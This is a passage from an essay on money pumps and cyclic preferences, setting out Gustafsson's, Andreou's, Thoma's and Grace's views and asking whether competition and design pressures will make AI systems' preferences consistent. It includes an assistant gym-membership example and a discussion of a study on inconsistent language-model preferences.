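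Every repair is also worse in some way by the agent's present preferences. Suppose the agent is an AI system designing a successor that ranks A above B and B above C. The successor will pay to swap C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

Grace doubts that there is a well-defined right way to correct inconsistent preferences, and suggests that how an agent corrects them will depend on its design. She expects most corrections to be modest. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire.

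### Are the preferences at fault?

An agent guided by any one of the values alone would have refused one of the three trades, so we can't blame the loss on any single value. If the agent has a fault, it must be in the majority rule or in how the agent applies it, and philosophers disagree about which.

Gustafsson blames the preferences that the rule produces. His Principle of Preferential Invulnerability holds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The Upfront Money Pump forces an agent with cyclic preferences to violate Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, so he concludes that nobody should have such preferences, including people who never meet a trader.

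The principle rests on the idea that there is no "rational luck". Many people think that a careless driver who gets home safely is no less careless than one who hits somebody. Gustafsson similarly thinks that your rationality shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in, so he doesn't mind that money pumps are rare. He can also set aside the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that cyclic preferences may have good effects, because he isn't trying to show that they have bad ones.

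The principle is open to doubt if a perfectly reasonable agent can face a dilemma in which every option is impermissible. Suppose someone makes two promises in good faith, and an accident then makes it impossible to keep both. She will break a promise whatever she does, but that doesn't mean there was anything wrong with her. If rational choice has dilemmas of this kind, a proof that cyclic preferences force an agent to act irrationally would not by itself show that the preferences are irrational.

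An agent with cyclic preferences may seem to be in such a dilemma even without a trader, because whichever option it picks, it prefers another. Someone who thinks it is always irrational to take an option when you prefer another will already consider this agent irrational, so the money pump adds nothing to their case.

Comparing outcomes by each value is more helpful here because it doesn't count against every option. A, B and C each rank first by one of the agent's values, while A- is worse than A by all three. The agent could therefore have avoided ending up worse off by every value.

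An agent can't always avoid a loss by every one of its values. Someone who can always take one more dollar, but loses everything if she never stops, is bound to end up with such a loss if all her values count money.

If rationality required her to avoid such losses, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability would imply that preferring more money to less is irrational. Gustafsson avoids this result by treating only exploitation, not the failure to take a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. We can avoid it by faulting an agent for a loss by every value only when some available plan would have avoided all such losses. In the three-value example, keeping A was such a plan.

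Chrisoula Andreou takes a different view in *Choosing Well*, which Thoma discusses. She thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational but that a series of choices leading to a foreseeable loss is not. Her main example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who gets more money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no money and no pain, to the last, where he is rich and in agony. Andreou thinks he can keep these preferences but should stop while his situation is still good, even though he would prefer to go one setting higher.

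For money pumps, she proposes that it is irrational to make a series of choices that leads to one option when another was available that was better in one respect and otherwise the same. This is close to the test for a dominated outcome. An agent that accepted her proposal could still choose by majority most of the time, but it would have to refuse at least one trade that two of its values favoured. For instance, it might swap A for C and C for B, and then refuse to pay to get A back.

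Thoma argues that Andreou could get much the same result without sorting outcomes into categories such as "good" and "terrible", by applying a stricter choice rule to the whole series. Both think we can judge a series of choices as a whole. Rabinowicz suggests instead that rationality is a requirement on each action rather than on the whole series.

Andreou's conclusion seems to require the fewest assumptions beyond the loss itself. The agent knew which offers were coming and could have done better by every one of its values, which is a good reason to criticize what it did over the whole series. To criticize its preferences too, we need to claim that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation. Someone who believes in rational dilemmas can reasonably reject that claim.

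### Whether exploiters will appear

The likelihood of exploitation doesn't matter to Gustafsson, but it matters for predicting how AI systems will behave. A common argument is that developers and competition will make advanced AI very capable, that a capable system wouldn't let anyone pump it, and that advanced AI will therefore have consistent preferences. Some philosophers doubt that the pressure from developers and competition will be enough to make its preferences consistent.

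Company boards are a good reason for doubt. They often decide by majority vote, so a board of three can have the same cycle as the three-value agent. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards still vote this way. Successive governments in a democracy can likewise prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Presumably the losses are small, or the procedures have benefits that make up for them.

An exploiter also needs to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can run the pump. Someone determined to take the agent's money could instead use fraud, threats or better information, all of which work against consistent agents too.

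Removing every cycle could also take a lot of effort. The same effort might make an AI system better at spotting fraud or understanding the stock market, which would probably save it more money. Checking that all its choices are consistent may take more computation than it has, unless it ignores many of the differences between situations. A more capable system might find consistency even harder, because it notices more differences that it could care about.

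A system with good foresight could perhaps avoid most money pumps without changing its preferences. But an adversary with a copy of an AI system could test it on thousands of offers to find a cycle, which is hard to do with a person. Trades can also go in a circle by accident, without an exploiter.

These arguments make complete immunity unlikely, but an agent may still face some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations an AI system often encounters. Grace argues that avoidable losses create this pressure because the agent may want to change itself, its designers may want to change it, and consistent competitors may do better.

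In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the $5 one, because it excludes most of the day, including the morning classes.

If the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, it has no reason to change. Grace supposes instead that it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, but gives these aims different weights in different comparisons. It then has a reason of its own to change, even if an observer could explain its purchases as consistent. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only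 the second couple has a disagreement to resolve.

A reason to change may not be enough. AI Impacts lists four conditions, apart from outside intervention, that an agent would probably have to meet:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss motivates it to become consistent. (It might conclude instead that losing the money was fine because it liked every trade, which is Grace's own objection to the pizza story.)
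- It is able to change its preferences.

An agent that remembers nothing between offers may fail the first condition, since each trade looks like an improvement. The three-value agent might fail the second. A single cycle leaves it 0.3 points worse off by each value, but any of the three repairs might leave it a point or more worse off by some value whenever it has to choose between items.

AI Impacts therefore says the pressure is real but may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that AI systems may be easier to change.

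Designers may have reasons to intervene that the agent doesn't share. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, so it has nothing to correct, but you and the system together could have done better. If you retrain it to value red balls as you do, you are choosing that repair based on your own values.

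Designers would first have to find the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies in language models' choices, for any combination of model and dataset it tested. But the test used a demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the condition requires it to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A model that did so only 60% of the time would fail, even though its usual preferences (A over B, B over C and A over C) don't form a cycle. To find out whether anyone could pump a model, designers would have to look for actual cycles and check whether the model would pay to go round them.
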